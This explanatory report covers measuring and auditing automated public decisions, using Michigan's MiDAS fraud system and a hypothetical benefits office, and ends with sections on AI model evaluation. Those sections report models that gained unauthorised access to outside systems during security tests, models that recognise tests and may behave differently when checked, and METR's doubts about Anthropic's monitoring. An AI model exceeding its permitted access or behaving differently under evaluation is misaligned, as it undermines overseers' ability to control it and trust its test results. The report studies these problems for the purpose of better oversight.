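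Appealing was also expensive. In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), an advocate said people took time off work for fraud hearings, which were supposed to be held in person. The claimants in an earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), alleged that the state denied people accused of fraud the free advocate it offered others.

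Those who did appeal usually succeeded. An audit the state's auditor published in February 2016 found that judges had upheld only 8% of fraud findings and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, FOX 17 reported. But the backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and the agency didn't switch off automated fraud decisions until that August.

The agency then reviewed the cases in which nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for October 2013 to August 2015, and the overall share comes from Michigan Public (2017):

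| Who made the original finding | Cases without an appeal | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Investigator, after the computer opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

Only 4,955 cases from the same period had been resolved on appeal. If 92% of the findings in those cases were not upheld, appeals identified about 4,600 unsound findings, while the review identified about 44,000. Appeals therefore overstated the error rate, at 92% instead of about 70%, but revealed only about a tenth of the errors.

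Investigators made far fewer mistakes than the computer, but the agency still reversed almost half of their findings (second row). According to the 2020 ruling, staff could make fraud decisions using the same logic trees as the computer, so a person's involvement didn't guarantee an independent judgment.

A "reversed" case also doesn't mean the agency owed the claimant money. In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at detecting overpayments than these figures suggest, but it was penalizing people for fraud. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review, in which 20,965 of 22,427 cases were found not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

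The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million, but compensation took longer. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, but a court had excluded anyone from whom the state first took money before 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that only 3,206 people qualified. Final approval came in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), more than ten years after the first of the reviewed cases.

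### Estimating errors from appeals

The invented benefits office can avoid Michigan's mistake by auditing the cases of people who don't appeal. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 applicants after changing its tool and its reviews. Of these, 50 appeal and 30 win.

Neither the 60% success rate nor the 3% of refusals known to be errors (30 cases) is the office's error rate. The success rate is skewed because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and the 3% figure is accurate only if every unchallenged refusal was correct.

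To find out about the other 950 refusals, senior caseworkers check 200 of them at random and find that 16 are wrong, or 8%. Scaled up to 950, that is 76 wrong refusals. Adding the 30 from appeals gives:

estimated errors = 30 + 950 × (16 / 200) = 106, or 10.6% of refusals

The margin of error is about 32 refusals, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%. Even 7% is more than twice the 3% found through appeals.

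In the same figures, about 28% of wrongly refused applicants appealed (30 out of 106), compared with 2% of those refused correctly (20 out of 894). Applicants are fairly good at judging whether they have a case, but most of those who have one still don't appeal.

The audit also gives the office a duty to find the other people it wrongly refused. It can pay the 16 people already found, but about 60 more remain among the 750 unchecked files. If 12 of the 16 mistakes concern people who recently changed jobs, the office should reopen every refusal of that kind. If the mistakes have nothing in common, it may have to check all 750 files.

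### Measures for an appeals process

NIST suggests measuring whether people know they can give feedback, how many do so, and the type, rate and results of their appeals. The office should also measure how long a remedy takes and how results differ between groups.

To measure awareness, the office could phone 200 people it has refused and ask what they would do if they thought the decision was wrong. Asking "Did you know that you can appeal?" would give away the answer. If 110 describe the right procedure, awareness is 55%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Knowing this helps to interpret the participation rate, because an appeal rate of 5% could mean that most decisions are sound or that most people don't know what to do.

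The reason for each successful appeal matters too. Michigan's agency pointed out that people often bring facts to a hearing that it had never seen. Suppose 12 of the benefits office's 30 reversals were due to new documents, 10 to mistakes by the tool and 8 to mistakes by staff. Retraining the tool would not have prevented the first 12, but a clearer request for documents might have.

The success rate of appeals is easy to manipulate. Suppose applicants would win 30 of 50 appeals against an office's decisions, a rate of 60%. If the office settled the 20 strongest cases before their hearings, applicants would win only 10 of the remaining 30, and the published rate would fall to 33% even though the office's decisions had not improved. The office should therefore count settled cases as reversals.

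Time to remedy should be measured from the refusal to the payment, because measuring only the hearings can miss most of the delay. If hearings take 4 weeks but successful applicants wait a median of 11 weeks for their money, the other 7 weeks include the time they spent understanding the letter, finding documents and getting advice.

Results by group can reveal a problem that the success rate hides. Suppose half of the 1,000 refused applicants speak English fluently and half don't:

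| | Fluent English | Limited English |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 500 | 500 |
| Appealed | 40 | 10 |
| Won | 24 | 6 |
| Wrong refusals in the audit | 5 of 97 | 11 of 103 |
| Estimated wrong refusals in total | 48 | 58 |
| Share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected | 50% | 10% |

Appeals correct a tenth of the mistakes about people with limited English and half of those about other people. The hearings look fair, since both groups win 60% of their appeals, but people with limited English appeal less often (2% against 8%), and that gap is too large to be luck. The audit is too small to show that the tool and staff also make more mistakes about them, since the difference between 5 and 11 mistakes could be luck. Translating the letters would be a sensible first step, and next quarter's appeal rates would show whether it helped.

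### Ways of consulting people

An appeal comes after a decision and concerns one case, so it gives people no say in whether the office should use the tool or what counts as an acceptable mistake. The office has to consult them on those questions, ideally before it buys the tool.

Interviews are the simplest method. Twenty conversations with people who have waited for a delayed payment might reveal that the third week is much worse than the first because rent falls due then, though they won't show how common delays are. The office could then measure how many eligible people wait more than two weeks, in addition to how many it wrongly flags. NIST recommends settings where users can share their doubts openly. An applicant is unlikely to criticise the office to the caseworker deciding her claim, so it might be better for an advice centre to run the interviews.

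A standing panel of applicants can follow the tool over time. Its members learn to read the results and can ask why the office did not keep a promise it made last quarter. They also become less typical of applicants as they gain experience, so the office should replace some of them each year.

In a citizens' jury, a small group of people, usually recruited to reflect the wider population, hears from experts for several days and then makes recommendations. Two such juries in England in 2019 considered whether they would accept less accurate AI in exchange for explanations. Jurors mostly put accuracy first for medical decisions but wanted explanations for decisions about jobs and criminal justice. Few people answering the same question in a quick survey would have known what the tradeoff involved.

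Advocacy groups see many cases and know which problems recur. NIST suggests working with them to interpret results. They can also speak for people too frightened or busy to attend a meeting, though a group that mainly helps tenants may know little about applicants who live with relatives. Michigan now has a workgroup of advocates for labour, business and unemployed people, and has added six advocates to help with appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025).

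### Two consultations with different results

David G. Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how public consultation changed the formula that ranks American patients waiting for a kidney. The formula isn't AI, but its designers also had to decide what to measure. In the 2000s they proposed ranking patients largely by how many extra years of life a transplant would give them. This would have saved the most years of life in total, but it favoured younger and healthier people. Patients and others objected at public meetings and in written comments, and federal officials worried about age discrimination.

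The system that took effect in 2014 uses expected survival to prioritise patients only for the top fifth of kidneys. For the others, waiting time counts for much more, and it now starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if she joined the list years later. The process took about a decade, and the legal concerns make it hard to say how much the patients achieved on their own. The designers' estimate of survival was accurate enough from the start. The objection was that survival was the wrong thing to maximise, which no test of accuracy would have revealed.

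Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a tool to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the council opposed the tool and the city piloted it anyway. The city dropped Smart Check only after the pilot produced disappointing results, including new signs of bias.

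The city may still have acted in good faith. It had put unusual effort into making the tool fair, and officials may have thought a trial would resolve the council's doubts. But some of those doubts were about whether the city should treat applicants as suspects at all, which a lower error rate could not settle.

### Extractive and decorative participation

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano, warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people to make a project look legitimate. The paper also argues that participation can be extractive, because companies benefit from people's knowledge and labour, often without paying or even telling them. People who label data or correct a model's mistakes are participating in its design, even if their work isn't recognised as participation.

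Consulting people without giving them real power can be reasonable. The benefits office will make decisions about applicants with or without a panel, and even a panel with little power may point out a fault that nobody else has noticed. Twelve volunteers also have no obvious right to overrule an elected council that answers to the whole city. If every consultation had to give participants real power, cautious managers might stop consulting.

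That reply justifies consulting people on limited questions, but not presenting those questions as broader than they are. Three conditions help to separate useful consultation from consultation done for show, and the most important is that participants can change the decision. Before the first meeting, the office should publish which choices are still open, and not using the tool should be one of them. If the city has already signed a five-year contract, the panel can only discuss details.

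The benefits office should also pay participants, since it pays the consultants in the same meeting. Before inviting anyone, it should check whether the fee would count as income and reduce their benefit.

Finally, the office should report what it did with each recommendation. If a panel makes 12 recommendations, the office might adopt 5, reject 4 with reasons and leave 3 unanswered. These counts could mislead, because the 5 adopted might all concern the wording of letters while the 4 rejected concern whether to suspend payments. If the panel ranked its recommendations by importance beforehand, readers could see whether the office had rejected the most important ones.

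Agencies can also consult experts and then ignore their advice. According to the 2020 ruling, a consulting firm advised Michigan's agency to have examiners review the computer's recommendations and to tell people clearly that they had to answer the questionnaire. The agency let the computer decide most cases alone and left the warning off the form. But the firm had also recommended offering fewer answers that led to findings of no fraud, which claimants would have had good reason to oppose.

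### The US federal memorandum

Memorandum M-25-21 (2025) from OMB, the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes AI used to decide on benefits, detect fraud or impose penalties in benefit programmes.

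For these uses, agencies must give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", without unnecessary burdens. Agencies must also let users and the public submit feedback where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the AI. OMB suggests methods such as usability tests, public hearings and requests for comments, but leaves the choice to each agency. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

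Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that several did so, while others reclassified some uses or were still working on the requirements.

Whether an AI tool counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not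 be covered by the safeguards.

The argument for the exemption is sound if officials review the evidence independently. An agency can measure whether they do by planting mistakes or by auditing past decisions blind. In Michigan, the agency reversed 44% of the findings that investigators had made, which is a reason to check. An agency that claims the exemption without such evidence is assuming that officials review independently because their job requires it.

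M-25-21 would not have covered MiDAS, because it binds federal agencies, not states, and its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A claimant accused of fraud would hardly care whether the system used a logic tree or a neural network, so an office that wants to protect applicants should give them the same right of appeal in both cases.

### Rights in the European Union

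The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include cases where a law authorises such decisions and protects people's interests. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and complain to a data protection authority.

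In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores for lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even when a person makes the final decision. A benefits office therefore can't assume that a caseworker's signature exempts its tool from the rules on automated decisions.

The AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds a right to complain to a national market surveillance authority. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain, so an advice centre could report a pattern that no single applicant would notice. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act doesn't entitle the applicant to her money back, and she would still need an ordinary appeal to get it.

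The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. It would not be enough to tell her "The system assessed your file". She would at least have something to dispute if she were told "The tool flagged a difference between your declared income and your employer's records, and a caseworker then refused the claim".

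This right will probably start to matter in practice in December 2027, when the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply. One of those duties is to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Until then, an applicant who is turned down may have no reason to ask what part AI played in the decision.

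## Checking whether the measurements work

A month with few reported problems at the benefits office can mean that little went wrong, or that the tests, audits and appeals missed the problems. To find out which, the office has to test its measurements too. Four checks help: comparing predictions with results, planting known faults, comparing two sources of reports, and asking what each metric has changed.

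### Predicting results in use

Before each release, the office writes down what it expects the audits to find afterwards. Suppose a new version of the chatbot misstates the rules in 10 of 500 test answers, or 2%, and caseworkers will audit 1,600 live answers in the first month. Luck affects both samples, so the margin has to cover both:

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/500 + 1/1,600)) = 0.014

The office predicts a misstatement rate between 0.6% and 3.4%. If the audit finds 72 misstatements, or 4.5%, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The test questions may have been easier than real ones, or the rules may have changed since the test.

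A record of many predictions is more useful than a single miss. For 20 predictions with 95% margins, about 19 live results should fall within the margins. If only 13 do, and the live results are worse than predicted in all seven misses, the test is consistently too easy and needs new questions.

A model's record in public use can also support a favourable test result, although a few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about rare events. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very low. METR said it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

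### Planting known faults

The office has already used planted mistakes to test its red team and its reviewers. It can use them to test the whole programme by following each fault until somebody acts on it. Suppose it plants 40, including outdated pages in a test copy of the rulebook, wrong decisions in invented files and invented complaints about serious errors:

| Stage | Faults that got this far |
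|---|---|
| Planted | 40 |
| Somebody noticed the fault | 30 |
| The fault reached the person responsible | 21 |
| That person took the planned action in time | 12 |

Staff noticed 30 of the 40 faults (75%) but dealt with only 12 (30%). More testing could catch at most the 10 faults that nobody noticed, and would not help with the 18 that staff noticed but did not deal with.

Planting faults only in the records being searched cannot show whether relevant records were left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such an omission. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff came across relevant transcripts that the scan had left out, and found a fourth incident. Faults planted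 among the 141,000 would not have exposed the omission, so the office should plant its own in the raw records, before anyone selects which ones to search.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew about the four when it designed the wider search, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar incident.

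Safeguards can fail unnoticed too. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. A daily test message that the classifier should always block might have revealed the gap much sooner, if the message passed through the affected part of the system.

### Comparing two channels

Suppose complaints reveal 60 faulty decisions in a year and an audit finds 40, with 12 on both lists. The office knows of 88 faulty decisions. As with the flaws that two red teams found separately, the overlap gives a rough estimate of the total:

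estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

About 112 faulty decisions would then be on neither list. With only 12 matches, luck alone could move the estimate by about 75 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the two channels are independent, so that a faulty decision that led to a complaint was as likely as any other to turn up in the audit. In practice, applicants and auditors, like red teams, tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, so the estimate is usually too low. For example, in another 100 faulty decisions, a wrong income figure might have overwritten the right one, so that the file looks correct and the applicant never learns what happened. Neither channel would find these, and the office would still estimate 200 faulty decisions when the true number was 300.

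The estimate can also be too high. If auditors skipped half of the files with complaints, the overlap would fall to 6 and the audit's total to 34, which would raise the estimate to 340. Failing to match records that belong to the same person also inflates the estimate.

If the audit was random, the office can check the result by scaling up the auditors' count. Suppose they examined a quarter of all decisions. The 40 faults they found would suggest a total of 160, which is close enough to the other estimate of 200, given the margins of error. If they examined only a tenth, the total would be 400, and the office should find out why the two estimates disagree. Perhaps the auditors looked harder at files that contained a complaint.

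### Retiring metrics

Every metric takes staff time, and each new chart adds false alarms. Once a year, the office should therefore ask which decisions each metric has changed:

| Metric | Decision it changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement rate | The office closed income questions to the chatbot | Keep |
| Attempts to extract another applicant's file | None, but one success would shut the chatbot down | Keep |
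| Delay caused by wrong flags | None, although it exceeded its threshold twice | Keep, and ask why nobody acted |
| Average length of a chat | None, and nobody can name a result that would | Retire |

Retiring every metric that changed no decisions would be a mistake, because a metric can be worth keeping to detect problems even in a year when none occur. Retiring them all would also let a manager ignore an inconvenient result and then abolish the metric for having had no effect. Before dropping a metric, the office should ask the applicants' panel and local advice centres whether they use it, since its effect on their decisions counts too.

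### Models that recognise tests

All these checks are harder when the system behaves differently during testing. Some models can detect that they are being tested, perhaps because the scenario is too neat or resembles tests in their training data. In Vohra and Ravikiran's bias audit, models usually recognised the simplest version of the test when asked about it.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, a good result may show only how it behaves when it expects someone to be checking. If a model passes 500 tests, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.6%. But if it recognised 400 of those tests, only the other 100 provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't expect a check, and the limit rises to 3%. A bad result is usually more informative, although a model that believes a scenario is fictional might do something it would avoid in real life. That belief can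 also be wrong, as in Anthropic's four incidents, where the evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

Because models can recognise that they are being tested, evaluators build tests from real tasks and look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning or internal activity. They also compare runs with and without such signs, and keep monitoring models after release. None of these methods is conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In its March review, METR thought recognition might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

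### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The August report covers February to July 2026. It raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might act against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

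Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

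The agreement rests on the models' limited capabilities. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so a "low" rating for July's models provides little reassurance about next year's. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

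Anthropic had explained its general position five days earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would give outside evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and conclusions. It had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

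The first results of closer access appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A threshold is much less useful if people with access to the evidence can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

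Readers could check little of the reasoning themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to share its main conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

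### Who checks, and what they may see

Assessors with the most access often have the least independence:

| Assessor | What they may see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers | Usually the most, including drafts and failed tests | Their employer controls their careers and can overrule them |
| Hired auditors | Whatever the contract allows | The organisation often chooses them, pays them and limits what they publish |
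| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | They may lack staff or expertise, and may arrive after the harm |

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, gives national authorities access to the documentation and datasets of high-risk systems and, under strict conditions, to their source code. A hired auditor gets this access only if the client grants it.

Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR falls short of a stricter standard. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR on those grounds. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic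 can revoke any authority it has given METR.

METR's published disagreements are some evidence that those ties have not silenced it. The concern about authority remains, since METR can object to a release but cannot stop it. For the benefits office, the city council should appoint the auditor and receive the report, so that the managers under review can't dismiss the auditor or shelve the findings.

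### New demands for audits

In the United States, outside audits of the largest AI developers are moving from individual arrangements towards a general expectation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

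- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before anyone has examined a model.

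Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Neither the accord nor the Illinois law would require an audit of a city's benefits tool.

### Whether audits become a formality

Critics fear that auditors will end up checking paperwork to confirm that a company followed its own procedures, even if those procedures miss the danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it may be too early to talk about auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about this risk that are precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

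Evidence from older fields gives the critics some support. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

The same study tested a remedy. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. They later added pay for accuracy. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much each contributed, but it is strong evidence that the terms of an audit affect whether it works.

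The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the work of firms that audit the finances of companies listed in the United States. In about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, it found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The share among all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately selects many risky ones. Still, audits can remain weak after decades of professional standards, and outsiders might not know about the weaknesses without inspections.

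Cotra's objection is harder to overcome because the method is missing, and better terms wouldn't change that. An auditor can still verify narrower facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported, searched all its records and acted when a result crossed a threshold. The auditor should state separately whether those tests could have detected the danger.

A benefits office can copy much of the Gujarat design. The city could draw its auditor at random from an approved list, pay a fixed fee and hire someone else to repeat part of the work. If the first auditor had judged 20 of 200 files wrongly, rechecking 20 files at random would have nearly a 90% chance of catching at least one mistake.
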